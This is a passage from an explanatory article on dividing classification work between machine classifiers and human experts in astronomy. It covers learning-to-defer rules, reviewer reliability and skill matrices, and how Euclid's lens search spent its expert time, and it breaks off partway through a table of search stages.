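People also decided what counted as an anomaly. Some of the 163 ordinary objects were image flaws or unusual star fields, which look different from the rest of the archive but are of little scientific interest. A program that scored images only by how much they differed from the rest would not reliably rank these below a new lens. Active learning lets an expert teach the program which unusual images are scientifically interesting.

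That teaching also limits what the program can find. AnomalyMatch gave high scores to lensed quasars, in which a galaxy's gravity produces several images of one bright source, before its training set contained any. But lensed quasars resemble the lenses and mergers it had learned from. O'Ryan and Gómez acknowledge that AnomalyMatch would probably miss anomalies with fundamentally different shapes.

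## When an expert will do better than the classifier

Confidence thresholds, prediction sets and anomaly scores all pick out objects that a classifier may get wrong. Sending those objects to an expert improves the catalogue only under three conditions:

1. The classifier's confidence is low on the objects it gets wrong.
2. The expert is right more often than the classifier on those objects.
3. The errors avoided are worth more than the expert's time.

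Low confidence picks out many errors, as it did for the Serengeti networks, but it misses confident mistakes about unfamiliar objects such as the blazar AT 2024uln.

An expert loses the advantage over the classifier when an image is too faint or blurred to show what the object is. In *Galaxy Classification by Human Eyes and by Artificial Neural Networks*, a comparison from the 1990s, the two most experienced astronomers left about a third of the images unclassified because those images were saturated or of low quality. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of AI models on survey alerts, let its five astronomers answer "Don't Know" for similar reasons. Another look at the same image probably won't settle such a case, though a deeper image or a spectrum might.

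Experts have an advantage when they have information the classifier lacks. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a radiologist who has the patient's medical records when the classifier has only the X-ray. Similarly, an astronomer can look up older images of the same patch of sky.

### What a fallible expert does to the review band

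The earlier thresholds of 0.02 and 0.90 assumed a perfect reviewer. Suppose instead that the expert misses 10% of real objects and accepts 5% of the others. The costs are the same as before: 1 for a review, 10 for a false entry and 50 for a missed object. For a candidate with probability *p* of being real,

cost of review = 1 + (0.10 × 50)*p* + (0.05 × 10)(1 − *p*) = 1.5 + 4.5*p*

Rejecting the candidate automatically costs 50*p*, so review is cheaper when

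1.5 + 4.5*p* < 50*p*, which gives *p* > 1.5 ÷ 45.5 = 0.033

Accepting it automatically costs 10(1 − *p*), so review is cheaper when

1.5 + 4.5*p* < 10 − 10*p*, which gives *p* < 8.5 ÷ 14.5 = 0.586

The review band shrinks from 0.02–0.90 to about 0.03–0.59. Nearly all the change is at the upper end, where most candidates are real and the expert's main effect is to reject some of the real ones. At a probability of 0.85, the expected loss is 5.3 for review and 1.5 for automatic acceptance.

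In the earlier example of 100,000 candidates, the team would still review the same 7,000, but the expert's mistakes would add 80 missed objects and 310 false entries, raising the total cost from 13,000 to 20,100. The cost without review is 26,000, so review now saves 5,900 instead of 13,000.

Expert review helps less with faint images. If the expert misses 40% of the real objects among them and accepts 20% of the others, the expected loss from review is 3 + 18*p*, and review is the best option only when *p* is between 0.09 and 0.25. For a faint candidate at 0.50, where the classifier is least certain, the expected loss is 12 with review and 5 with acceptance. Sending the most uncertain faint candidates to experts would therefore be worse than accepting them without review.

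These sums treat the expert's verdict as final, but a team could combine it with the classifier's probability. Suppose an expert who rejects 10% of real candidates and accepts 5% of false ones rejects a candidate that the classifier gave a 0.85 probability of being real. The odds that it is real fall from 5.67 to 5.67 × (0.10 ÷ 0.95) = 0.60, a probability of 0.37. That is still above 1/6, the threshold above which accepting has a lower expected loss than rejecting, so the team should accept the candidate whatever the expert decides, which makes the review unnecessary. This calculation assumes that the expert and the classifier err independently, which is unlikely for faint images, where both tend to fail.

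### Learning when to defer

A system that learns to defer estimates the expert's chance of being right on each object as well as its own. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the rule for a single expert:

defer if P(expert is right | object) ≥ P(most likely class | object)

This version counts all errors equally and assigns no cost to the expert's time. Charusaie and colleagues describe a more general version that adds costs for both the expert and the classifier. Mao points out that abstention is the special case with one expert and a constant cost.

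Three invented galaxy images show how the rule differs from a confidence threshold.

| Image | Classifier's top probability | Expert's chance of being right | Who decides |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Clear spiral | 0.97 | 0.95 | Classifier |
| Bright but unusual ring | 0.60 | 0.90 | Expert |
| Faint smudge | 0.60 | 0.55 | Classifier |

A confidence threshold would treat the ring and the smudge the same way. Deferral sends only the ring to the expert, but the smudge may still deserve a low grade in the catalogue.

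To train such a system, a team needs three things for each example: the object, its true class, and the answer that this particular expert gave. The usual method adds one output to the network, "defer", alongside the classes. The network converts its raw scores into shares that sum to 1, and training minimises

loss = −ln(share for the true class) − ln(share for "defer")

where the last term counts only if the expert was right. The loss is lowest when each class's share is proportional to its probability and the "defer" share is proportional to the expert's chance of being right. If two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the expert is right 80% of the time, the shares are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. "Defer" has the largest share, so the object goes to the expert.

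The experts' answers are the hard part to obtain. Charusaie and colleagues note that most datasets record a majority vote or an objective measurement, and that one expert cannot realistically label everything. Published systems have used between 700 and 179,200 labelled samples, often several thousand, according to Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*

Rare objects make the shortage worse. As with calibration, a random sample would contain too few real objects, so a team would have to test its experts on a set with a higher share of them. Even with 100 real objects, an expert who misses 10 could have a true miss rate from about 5% to 18%, which would put the upper threshold in the cost calculation above anywhere from 0.71 down to 0.46.

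### Galaxy Zoo Express

One of the first tests of dividing catalogue work between people and a classifier used old votes from Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers classify galaxy images. In *Integrating Human and Machine Intelligence in Galaxy Morphology Classification Tasks*, Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018) replayed votes from the project's second phase in their original order. They used only the votes on the first question, whether a galaxy is smooth or has features such as a disc.

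Each galaxy began with a 50% probability of having features. Each volunteer's vote raised or lowered that probability by an amount that depended on how well the volunteer had done on galaxies that professional astronomers had also labelled. The system stopped collecting votes on a galaxy once its probability reached 99% or fell to 0.4%.

Each night, a classifier learned from the galaxies retired so far, using five measurements of their shape. Once its accuracy had levelled off, it could retire any galaxy it gave a probability of at least 90% or at most 10%. The rest stayed with the volunteers, but the classifier could try them again on later nights.

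| | Original project | Weighted votes | Weighted votes and classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Days of project time | 430 | 92 | 32 |
| Galaxies retired | 285,962 | 226,124 | 210,803 |
| Votes used | 14.1 million | 2.3 million | 0.94 million |
| Completeness | – | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Purity | – | 86.7% | 83.2% |

The combined system retired 73.7% of the galaxies in 32 days, using 0.94 million votes. The original project collected a fixed number of votes per galaxy and would have needed at least 35 to settle this question reliably, so the same number of votes would have covered at most 26,768 galaxies. Beck and colleagues therefore describe the combined system as at least eight times faster. Much of that gain came from weighting the votes, which cut the number needed per galaxy from 35 to about 10. Adding the classifier cut it to 4.4.

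The classifier also lowered completeness (here, the share of galaxies with features that the system labelled correctly) from 99% to 94%. The drop in purity is harder to interpret because the "true" labels were the volunteers' majority votes. The classifier labelled 7,060 galaxies as having features when most volunteers had called them smooth. Beck and colleagues looked at several hundred of these and judged that most did have features. Handing those galaxies to volunteers would have made the catalogue worse.

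Galaxy Zoo Express used abstention rather than deferral in the strict sense. It estimated each volunteer's skill only to weight votes, and did not estimate whether volunteers would do better than the classifier on a particular galaxy. Some galaxies were hard for people too. In the run without a classifier, about 19,000 galaxies were still unsettled after 92 days. Some had received few votes, but others remained unsettled after all their available votes had been counted. Across all the unsettled galaxies, volunteer opinion clustered around 60% for "smooth".

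### Training a classifier to complement people

If people will handle some of the cases, a classifier doesn't need to be equally good at all of them. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, tested whether training should take this into account. They used Galaxy Zoo images in five classes, 10,000 for training and 4,000 for testing. For each image, they took one volunteer's answer as the human answer and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the correct one.

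The "fixed" approach first trained the classifier to be as accurate as possible by itself, then trained the system to decide when to consult the volunteer. The "joint" approach trained both together, so errors on images that would go to the volunteer counted less in the classifier's training. In one version of each approach, the system predicted the volunteer's likely answers, estimated how much each would improve the final decision, and asked only if the average improvement exceeded a penalty for asking.

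Wilder and colleagues measured total loss, the error rate plus the cost of questions to the expert. Joint training reduced this loss over a range of question costs for the version that calculated the value of asking.

| Classifier | Smallest change | Average | Largest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One layer | 22% lower | 39% lower | 73% lower |
| Two layers, 50 hidden units | 2% lower | 9% lower | 14% lower |
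| Two layers, 100 hidden units | 1% higher | 9% lower | 14% lower |

The paper's text gives 10% to 15% for the two-layer classifiers, slightly more than these figures support. Asking the volunteer about every image produced more than twice the loss of any other method, so a single volunteer was useful in addition to the classifier but did poorly in place of it.

A second experiment, on images of lymph nodes, shows where the benefit comes from. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the images. Joint training lowered the classifier's error rate in that group from 29% to zero, but increased its errors on other images that the pathologists almost always got right. The total loss fell by only 2%, and the dataset had only 127 images, so the experiment is better evidence of how the method works than of how much it helps.

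Training the classifier together with the program that decides when to defer helps most when the classifier is simple, because a simple classifier cannot do well on every kind of image. Charusaie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. Let *d* measure the flexibility of the classifier and *r* the flexibility of the deferral program. In the worst case, training the two separately adds at least 1 ÷ (*d* + 1) to the error rate, and for well-chosen models it adds no more than *r* ÷ *d*. Both limits shrink as the classifier becomes more flexible.

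Separate training also lets the classifier learn from objects that the expert has never seen. A survey team with 100,000 labelled objects and 500 answers from its expert would have to discard most of its labels to train both parts together by the standard method. For a modern neural network, training the classifier first is probably the better choice.

### When the experts change

A learned deferral system is trained on the answers of specific experts, so if one leaves or a new one joins, the team usually has to collect more answers and retrain it. Bary and colleagues avoid this by using prediction sets. If the set contains one class, the system accepts it. If it contains several, the system looks up how well each expert has distinguished those classes in the past and picks the expert who has done it best.

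Suppose an object's prediction set is "supernova, active galaxy". One astronomer classifies 90% of all objects correctly but is right only 70% of the time when choosing between these two classes. Another is right 80% of the time overall and 95% of the time on this pair. The object goes to the second astronomer. Adding a third astronomer requires a record of their past answers but no retraining.

Bary and colleagues tested the method on small photographs in ten classes, each labelled by about 50 people. Its best accuracy was 99.6%, compared with 92.4% for the classifier alone and 99.0% for the most accurate person available for each image. To reach that accuracy, it sent about 5,600 of 9,000 images to people, so the classifier handled only about 3,400 alone. On a second dataset, where the classifier alone was already 99.1% accurate, the method consulted people on about 4 of 200 images and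 reached 99.4%.

The method also needs many past answers from each person. With fewer than about 15 per class, it did worse than the most accurate person in at least one test. Few astronomers have classified 15 examples of a rare kind of object whose correct classification is known. The method assumes that an expert is equally good at classifying all members of a class, so it does not account for someone who recognises bright supernovae but struggles with faint ones.

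An expert's accuracy can also change during a working day. Mou and colleagues give the deferral system a record of whether the expert's recent answers were right. In tests with three simulated people whose accuracy followed that of real annotators, this raised the system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points compared with ordinary deferral. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though one was too small to distinguish from chance.

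Withholding the feedback reduced the improvement by at most 0.4 points, so most of the improvement came from learning each person's usual pattern over time. This is encouraging for astronomy, where checking an expert's answer may require a spectrum that nobody has time to obtain. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also accounts for the effect of each deferred case on the expert's later performance.

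The choice of which cases to defer can affect the expert's accuracy. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral methods send people a disproportionate share of whichever class was rare in training. In a chest X-ray dataset where the rare class made up 3% of the training images, three methods that deferred 10% of all cases deferred 38% to 48% of that class. This is mostly useful for a catalogue of rare objects, since reviewers need to see those objects. But lay participants who classified galaxies from an unbalanced queue did worse on its most common class, so an expert's accuracy on a balanced test may not hold for the cases a system defers.

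### When the data change

A deferral rule can become unreliable on new data even if the experts stay the same. The rule is learned from past objects, so its estimates of how well the classifier and the expert perform may be wrong for new kinds of objects. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* addresses errors in the deferral decision by giving that decision its own prediction set, which can show that it is unclear whether the classifier or the expert would do better.

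Another option is to drop the learned rule and defer whenever the classifier is uncertain. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared the two approaches on a large collection of eye data, including data unlike the training set, and concluded that uncertainty measures may be a promising choice. However, ASTRANet's uncertainty scores missed nearly all the spectra from unseen classes, which is a reason for caution.

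Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that no single deferral policy works well when data keep changing. Their two methods estimate epistemic uncertainty and use it to choose between policies. Both outperformed existing methods at detecting fraud. A survey team could try the same approach by using a learned rule for familiar objects and sending unfamiliar ones to an astronomer with broad experience, but fraud data cannot show how well that would work in astronomy.

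## How reliable the human reviewers are

The cost calculations in the previous section assumed that the team knows how often its expert is wrong, but many teams treat expert verdicts as ground truth. The published estimate of how many lenses the Euclid search missed, for instance, assumes that the experts recognised every lens they saw. But when Holloway and colleagues added simulated lenses to the search, each stage of inspection missed some of them, even ones with bright arcs.

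Three problems can make a reviewer's verdict unreliable. Astronomers grading the same faint arc may disagree, and some would grade it differently if they saw it again a week later. One astronomer may be consistently more lenient or severe than the rest. All of them may also be influenced by how the arc is presented, perhaps after fifty galaxies without arcs or beside a classifier's score. Adding reviewers averages out the disagreement, and a team can measure leniency and correct for it. Neither remedy works against the effects of presentation if everyone sees the same kind of queue.

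### How much lens experts disagree

In *The impact of human expert visual inspection*, Rojas, Collett and colleagues (2023) analysed how 47 lens researchers and eight citizen scientists classified images from the Dark Energy Survey, a ground-based survey. Each participant looked at up to 1,489 images and called each one a certain lens (scored 1), a probable lens (2/3), probably not a lens (1/3) or very unlikely to be one (0).

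Participants often changed their answers when they saw an image again. The team showed 105 of the images twice, and people repeated their first answer 73% of the time. They repeated the two extreme answers about three-quarters of the time and the two middle ones about three-fifths of the time. Only about 2% of answers changed by more than one step.

Small teams are unreliable on borderline images. For images with middling scores, the average score from two randomly chosen people typically differed by 0.17 from the average of all the participants. The difference was 0.12 for teams of four and 0.07 for teams of eight. It took six people to get below 0.1 and 15 to get below 0.05. These figures measure how closely a small team matches the full group, which can itself be wrong.

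Individual reviewers also differed in how many of the known lenses they found. Some found about 60% with few false identifications, while stricter reviewers found about half as many. Experience, academic rank and self-reported confidence did not predict who would do well, so Rojas and colleagues advise reviewers to grade independently and not defer to senior colleagues. The 60% is far below the 90% assumed for the expert in the previous section, although the test included many arcs too faint or too small for anyone to see.

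### Weighting each answer by the reviewer's record

Space Warps, a website where volunteers search for gravitational lenses, accounts for differences in their skill. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes the site's first search, in which about 37,000 volunteers examined 430,000 images. The site mixed in training images, which either contained a simulated lens or were known to contain none. Each volunteer's answers to the training images are used to fill in a table called a skill matrix, such as this invented one.

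| | Image with a lens | Image without a lens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Volunteer says "lens" | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Volunteer says "no lens" | 0.15 | 0.90 |

In the Euclid version of the method, each entry is

(1 + times the volunteer gave that answer) ÷ (2 + training images of that kind seen)

This volunteer has seen 18 simulated lenses and marked 16 of them, which gives (16 + 1) ÷ (18 + 2) = 0.85. With the added 1 and 2, a newcomer's scores all start at 0.5, and a few lucky answers don't make anyone look perfect.

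Every image in the Euclid search started with a probability of 0.0005 of containing a lens. If the volunteer says "lens", Bayes' theorem gives

(0.0005 × 0.85) ÷ (0.0005 × 0.85 + 0.9995 × 0.10) = 0.0042

A "lens" answer makes a lens about eight times as likely, though still improbable. If the volunteer says "no lens", the probability falls to 0.00008. The next volunteer's answer updates the new probability in the same way. Four "lens" answers in a row from volunteers with this matrix would raise the probability to 72%.

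The same calculation corrects for leniency and severity, as five invented volunteers show.

| Volunteer | Says "lens" to lenses | Says "lens" to others | Probability after "lens" | Probability after "no lens" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skilled | 85% | 10% | 0.42% | 0.008% |
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 0.08% | 0.006% |
| Severe | 40% | 1% | 1.96% | 0.030% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Nearly always wrong | 5% | 95% | 0.003% | 0.94% |

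A "lens" from a lenient volunteer is weak evidence, but a "no lens" from the same person is strong evidence. For a severe volunteer, "lens" is the stronger evidence. Random guesses provide no evidence either way. Marshall and colleagues point out that a volunteer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the software learns to reverse their answers.

Skill matrices helped in the first search. With them, the method recovered around 90% of the simulated lenses with very few false detections. When Marshall and colleagues gave every volunteer the same fixed matrix instead, recovery never reached 80%, and it never reached 60% on a harder set of images. Rojas and colleagues also weighted their participants by skill, but the scores barely changed, which they attribute to most people performing similarly. They also had about 45 answers per image, enough for many individual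 differences to cancel out.

The method assumes that a volunteer is equally good at spotting all lenses, however faint. If three volunteers with the first matrix all overlook a faint arc, the probability drops from 0.0005 to 0.000002. But if their real chance of noticing such an arc is only 15%, their answers provide almost no evidence, and the probability should have dropped only to about 0.0004. The method also treats answers as independent, although volunteers could read other people's comments on an image before answering. Another reason to treat the results as scores rather than probabilities, given by Holloway and colleagues, is that the lenses in the training images are simulated.

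### Calibrating Euclid's experts

In 2026 the Euclid team applied the same idea to its own experts, who grade systems as A (sure lens), B (probable), C (possible) or X (not a lens). The calculation has three steps.

1. For each expert, average the marks that all the other experts gave each system, counting A as 3, B as 2, C as 1 and X as 0, and round to the nearest grade.
2. Compare the expert's own grades with these consensus grades to fill in a skill matrix with four rows and four columns.
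3. Recalculate every system's grade by Bayes' theorem, starting from a 25% chance of each grade and using the skill matrix of each expert who graded it.

The first step leaves out the expert's own marks because including them would partly compare the expert with themselves, making every expert look more reliable than they are.

Suppose a lenient expert gives an A to 87.5% of the systems that the other experts grade A, 52.5% of those they grade B, 15% of those they grade C and 2.5% of those they grade X. When this expert gives an A, there is a 56% chance that the consensus grade is A and a 33% chance that it is B. If a severe expert instead gives an A to 50% of the As, 5% of the Bs, and 2.5% each of the Cs and Xs, there is an 83% chance that a system this expert grades A has a consensus grade of A.

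Holloway and colleagues compared 19 of the experts, each of whom had graded more than ten of the 50 systems with the most grades. Some were much more likely than others to award an A. The team suggests differences in experience, fatigue and the vague line between "probable" and "possible" as reasons. It describes expert grading as "a subjective process" even after calibration.

Calibration puts all the experts on one scale, but they can still disagree about a particular arc. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science*, examined the grades that about 50 researchers gave in an earlier, smaller Euclid search. When five or fewer people graded a system, its final grade was considerably uncertain, especially in the middle of the scale. More graders would reduce that uncertainty, but the grade would still be only a rough guide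 to how likely the system is to be a lens. The boundaries between grades are also a matter of choice. An average mark of 2.2 is an A in that study but a B under the rules of the 2026 catalogue.

In the same study, 769 volunteers regraded the systems on the four-grade scale. For systems that the researchers had rejected, one researcher's answer was worth only 1.9 volunteers' answers. The comparison favours the researchers, because the "correct" grade was their own consensus. A single skill matrix for the whole crowd worked well for the rejected systems, but separate matrices were much better at identifying A grades.

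### Mistakes that all the experts make

Comparing reviewers' answers can show that one expert is more lenient than the others, but it cannot reveal a mistake they all make. Rojas and colleagues showed participants ground-based images of 11 lenses that astronomers had already confirmed with spectra and that are clear in sharper images from the Hubble Space Telescope. The participants classed them as non-lenses. Most of the arcs lie less than one arcsecond from the lensing galaxy, too close to separate from the galaxy's light by eye. Adding reviewers would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. A neural network gave some of the 11 high scores.

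Leave-one-out calibration can make such a mistake worse. If one expert learned to recognise these compact lenses while everyone else rejected them, the consensus grade would be X, and the expert's correct answers would be recorded in the skill matrix as too lenient. That expert's A grades would then count for less.

The mistake can also spread to the rest of the search. Volunteers in the regrading study saw the researchers' grades as feedback on the training images, so their later agreement with the researchers is not independent evidence. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine E* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used expert grades to calibrate neural networks, so a calibrated 90% from one of them means a 90% chance that experts would grade the system A or B, not a 90% chance that it is a lens.

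The Euclid team proposes calibrating the reviewers' grades against spectra. A spectrum can show that the arc and the galaxy in front of it lie at different distances, which visual inspection cannot establish. Existing sets of confirmed lenses are too small and too mixed, but the planned spectroscopic survey of 10,000 lenses should provide enough. The team could then replace each grade with a probability that the system is a lens.

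If the survey observes only highly graded candidates, it will expose false entries but not lenses that the experts rejected. Experts already seem to make few false identifications. Rojas and colleagues cite a campaign that observed 79 candidates, confirmed 53 and definitely ruled out only four. Most of the others are still likely to be lenses. Participants in their own study gave low average scores to all the known non-lenses, but the test left out spiral and ring galaxies, which are often mistaken for lenses. Missed lenses are the bigger concern, and finding them requires spectra of some rejected systems too.

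### When the deferral rule makes reviewers worse

People who design deferral rules usually assume that a reviewer's accuracy does not depend on which cases the reviewer receives. Pesenti and colleagues tested this assumption with galaxy images that a deferral program had sent to human review. They recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who had not left the browser tab more than once. Each person classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, after seeing 12 examples and practising on four images. One group had 75 galaxies of each kind, another had 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth, and a third had the reverse. All three groups received the same instructions and no feedback on their answers.

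The team treated the majority vote of earlier volunteers as the correct answer and removed images on which fewer than 60% of them had agreed. All three groups' images came from the same two pools, so the images in the skewed queues were not intrinsically harder. The 22% and 35% error rates for non-smooth images follow from the groups' overall accuracy.

| Queue | Errors on smooth galaxies | Errors on non-smooth galaxies | All errors |
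|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half and half | 28% | 22% | 25% |
| 90% smooth | 38% | 14% | 35% |
| 90% non-smooth | 21% | 35% | 34% |

People made more errors on whichever kind of galaxy was more common in their queue. The error rate rose by ten percentage points for smooth galaxies when they were in the majority, and by 13 points for non-smooth galaxies when they were. Accuracy on the less common kind rose, although for smooth galaxies this improvement could have been due to chance.

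The participants could tell the two kinds apart almost as well in the skewed queues as in the balanced one. Their accuracy, averaged equally over both kinds, was 75% in the balanced queue and 72% to 74% in the skewed ones. However, they changed how readily they gave each answer. The error rates imply that they answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time in the queue that was 90% smooth, and "non-smooth" about 61% of the time in the queue that was 90% non-smooth. They seem to have expected a fairly even mix and kept their answers close to it.

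In the skewed queues, a change of answer was more likely to be wrong after a long run of identical answers. Pesenti and colleagues compare this with students who doubt a correct answer in a multiple-choice exam because they have already chosen "B" several times in a row. They call this evidence exploratory, and it may be weak because the queues were skewed. Long runs in the mostly smooth queue tend to be runs of "smooth", so the change is usually to "non-smooth", which was right only about 20% of the time in that queue. The accuracy of changed answers would therefore fall somewhat with longer runs even if people ignored their previous answers.

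A deferral rule can by itself fill the reviewers' queue with mostly one class, because it defers more of whichever class was rare in training. When one team trained a galaxy classifier on progressively fewer examples of one class, that class's share of the deferred images rose from just over half to about 90% with two deferral methods, and from 46% to 67% with a third. Reviewers would then see mostly the class that is hardest for the classifier, and would become less accurate on it.

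The rule would also use the wrong figure for the reviewer's accuracy. For example, a reviewer might classify 78% of non-smooth galaxies correctly on a balanced test. The rule would then send such a galaxy to the reviewer whenever the classifier's chance of being right is below 78%. If the resulting queue is 90% non-smooth and the reviewer's accuracy on these galaxies drops to 65%, every deferral where the classifier's chance of being right is between 65% and 78% lowers the catalogue's expected accuracy.

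The participants were members of the public working for about ten minutes, so the size of the effect may differ for astronomers. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that their queue may have an uneven mix, but they did not test whether this helps. A team can also measure its reviewers' skill on a queue with the same mix as the real one.

### Rare targets, fatigue and visible scores

Pesenti and colleagues summarise research showing that in visual search, people miss more targets when these make up 10% or less of what they see. Researchers have found this prevalence effect in laboratories, simulated airport screening and breast cancer screening. People classifying galaxies, by contrast, did better on the scarce kind. Searching a cluttered image for a small object may differ from deciding which of two kinds a galaxy belongs to, and looking for a faint arc involves some of each.

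Rarity would matter more in some lens searches than in others. In the earlier Euclid search, only 7% of the systems that experts graded received an A or B, a rate at which the prevalence effect appears. In the 2026 search about half did, because networks and volunteers had already removed most of the other objects. The test by Rojas and colleagues cannot show whether the effect occurs when lenses are rare, since about a fifth of its images were known lenses.

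Space Warps faces the opposite risk, because it shows new volunteers lenses far more often than they occur in the sky. In the first search, a volunteer's first 60 images included about nine simulated lenses. To keep volunteers from becoming too optimistic, the site displayed how often simulations appeared and repeated in its feedback that real lenses are rare. Training images always made up at least a tenth of the total, to keep volunteers alert.

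There is little direct evidence on reviewer fatigue. Accuracy in the galaxy experiment did not change over the three blocks of 50 images, but 150 images is a small workload. Researchers in the earlier Euclid search graded a median of 448 systems, and one graded 8,032. Reviewers' standards may also drift. When participants in the study by Rojas and colleagues saw an image a second time, they raised their grade about 16% of the time and lowered it about 11% of the time. The two figures should be about equal if standards stay constant, so participants probably became slightly more lenient as they went on. A team could detect such a drift by repeating some images throughout a long grading session.

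Showing reviewers the classifier's prediction can affect their answers too. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which seeing a model's prediction drew people towards it and changed their performance. This effect, called anchoring, also undermines the Bayesian update, which counts the reviewer's answer as new evidence. If a classifier gives a candidate a 20% chance of being a lens and the skilled volunteer from the earlier table says "lens", the update raises the probability to 68%. But if the volunteer's answer only reflected the classifier's score, the probability should have stayed at 20%. A team can avoid counting the same evidence twice by hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded an answer.

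## Spending a fixed budget of expert time

Having several experts grade each candidate evens out their disagreements, but it leaves time for fewer candidates. Triage means choosing which candidates get that time. Under the cost rule used earlier, a team reviews every candidate between two thresholds, however many there are. With a fixed budget, each review takes time the experts could have used to find something elsewhere, so the team needs an order of review and a stopping point.

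### Most uncertain first or most promising first

A team can start with the candidates whose probability of being real is closest to 0.5, which improves the most doubtful decisions. It can instead start with the highest probabilities, which finds real objects fastest.

Suppose the classifier in the running example has calibrated scores, and the 10,940 objects it accepts fall into four groups.

| Probability real | Accepted objects | Real objects |
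|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 400 | 360 |
| 0.50 | 600 | 300 |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | 200 |
| About 0.01 | 7,940 | 90 |

The team has five hours, enough for 600 inspections at 30 seconds each, and its reviewers make no mistakes. If they start with the most uncertain objects, they inspect the 600 objects at 0.50 and find 300 real ones. If they start with the most promising objects, they inspect the 400 at 0.90 and 200 of those at 0.50, and find 460 real ones.

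The better review order depends on what happens to the objects nobody inspects. If the catalogue contains only objects that a person has confirmed, promising-first review gives 460 entries and uncertain-first review gives 300. If the team also accepts every uninspected object at 0.50 or above, both orders give 660 real entries, but the catalogue also contains 40 false ones with uncertain-first review and 200 with promising-first review.

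Searches for rare objects usually require a person to confirm each entry. In the Euclid lens catalogue, for example, an entry's grade summarises the opinions of the experts who looked at it, so an object no expert has seen cannot have a grade. Experts therefore mostly see the objects the classifier scores highest.

The two orders are also the same when no candidate has a probability above 0.5, because the most promising candidates are then also the most uncertain. This was roughly true of the 2025 Euclid search, where about one in six of the best network's top 1,000 objects was a likely lens. The 2026 networks were much better, so the choice of order now matters.

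When a team reviews the most promising objects first, nobody sees those that the classifier underrates. Retraining the classifier on the confirmed finds may then make it better only at finding similar objects. Holloway and colleagues acknowledge this risk of a circular training loop. To look for such biases, they added simulated lenses to the training data and showed volunteers some randomly chosen objects.

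### Equal quotas in the 2025 search

*The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A* (Walmsley, Holloway and colleagues, 2025) describes the first search of Euclid's main survey data, covering 63 square degrees. Five networks scored 1.09 million objects. The team sent the top 1,000 from each network straight to experts, a total of 4,712 objects after removing duplicates. Volunteers examined 115,329 objects, including 40,000 chosen at random, and their answers added 2,650 to the experts' list. Among these 7,362 candidates, the experts found 497 lenses of grade A (sure) or B (probable), about one for every 15 they inspected.

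Equal quotas let the team compare the networks, but they used expert time inefficiently for finding lenses. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C* (Lines, Collett and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

| Network | Grade A or B lenses in its top 1,000 |
|---|---:|
| Zoobot | 163 |
| 4-layer network | 103 |
| OU-100 | 36 |
| IncNet | 13 |
| LensVision | 7 |

Zoobot, which was first trained to describe galaxy shapes, ranked another 243 of the 497 lenses between 1,001 and 20,000. Those lenses made up 1.3% of the objects in that range, nearly twice the proportion in LensVision's top 1,000.

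Volunteers were much better than any network at picking out lenses. When Holloway and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to find half the lenses in the 2025 data, 68% of the objects that volunteers picked out were lenses, compared with 7.3% for Zoobot. But volunteers could not check all 68 million objects in the 2026 search. At the 2025 rate of about seven answers per image, that would take about 490 million answers, or 60 years at the pace of the 2026 search's first volunteer stage.

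### Turning ranks into purities

The 2026 team first did a quick search of 200 square degrees, which supplied 701 grade A and 544 grade B lenses for retraining the networks. It then measured the retrained networks' performance on a calibration field of 50 square degrees, picked at random from across the survey area.

For each of the five networks, volunteers looked at all of the top 2,000 objects in the field, half of the next 4,000 and a quarter of the next 8,000, so 6,000 objects covered 14,000 ranks. They also looked at about 30,000 objects chosen at random. Experts then graded the 3,100 objects that volunteers rated highest. Holloway and colleagues could use these grades to estimate what share of the objects at a given rank in each network's list were grade A or B lenses.

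The full 2,000 square degrees is 40 times the area of the calibration field, so rank 1,000 in the field corresponds to about rank 40,000 in the full data. If 8% of the objects a network ranks near 1,000 in the field are lenses, an object it ranks near 40,000 in the full data should have about an 8% chance of being one.

For every network, the team sent volunteers the objects down to the rank where that network's purity fell to 8%, so better networks contributed longer lists. The 8% applies to the last objects on each list, and the average purity of the whole list is higher.

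If the only aim is to find as many lenses as possible, the best way to divide inspections among the networks is to cut every list at the same purity. Suppose the next 1,000 objects on one network's list each have a 12% chance of being lenses, and the last 1,000 accepted from another's each have a 4% chance. Inspecting the first group instead of the second would find about 80 more lenses for the same work. Similar swaps would find more lenses until the purity at the cut is the same for every network.

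The 8% cut was a compromise between finding more lenses and requiring more inspections, and it had to fit the volunteers' capacity of roughly 100,000 objects. A second cut, at 80% purity, selected objects for experts to inspect directly.

Combining the scores of the two best networks gave a purer list than any single network. The team still took objects from every network's list, because the networks tended to select different kinds of lens. The team probably found slightly fewer lenses this way, but the sample was more varied.

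### From 68 million objects to 15,072 candidates

The main search covered the remaining 1,750 or so square degrees. It had three automatic or volunteer stages, and each could send its best candidates straight to the experts.

| Stage | Sent to experts | Sent to next stage | Rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five networks | 8,500 | 140,000 | 60 million |
| Volunteers say "lens" or "no lens" | 2,500 | 28,000 | 110,000 |
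| Volunteers give grades | 4,900 | – | 23,000 |

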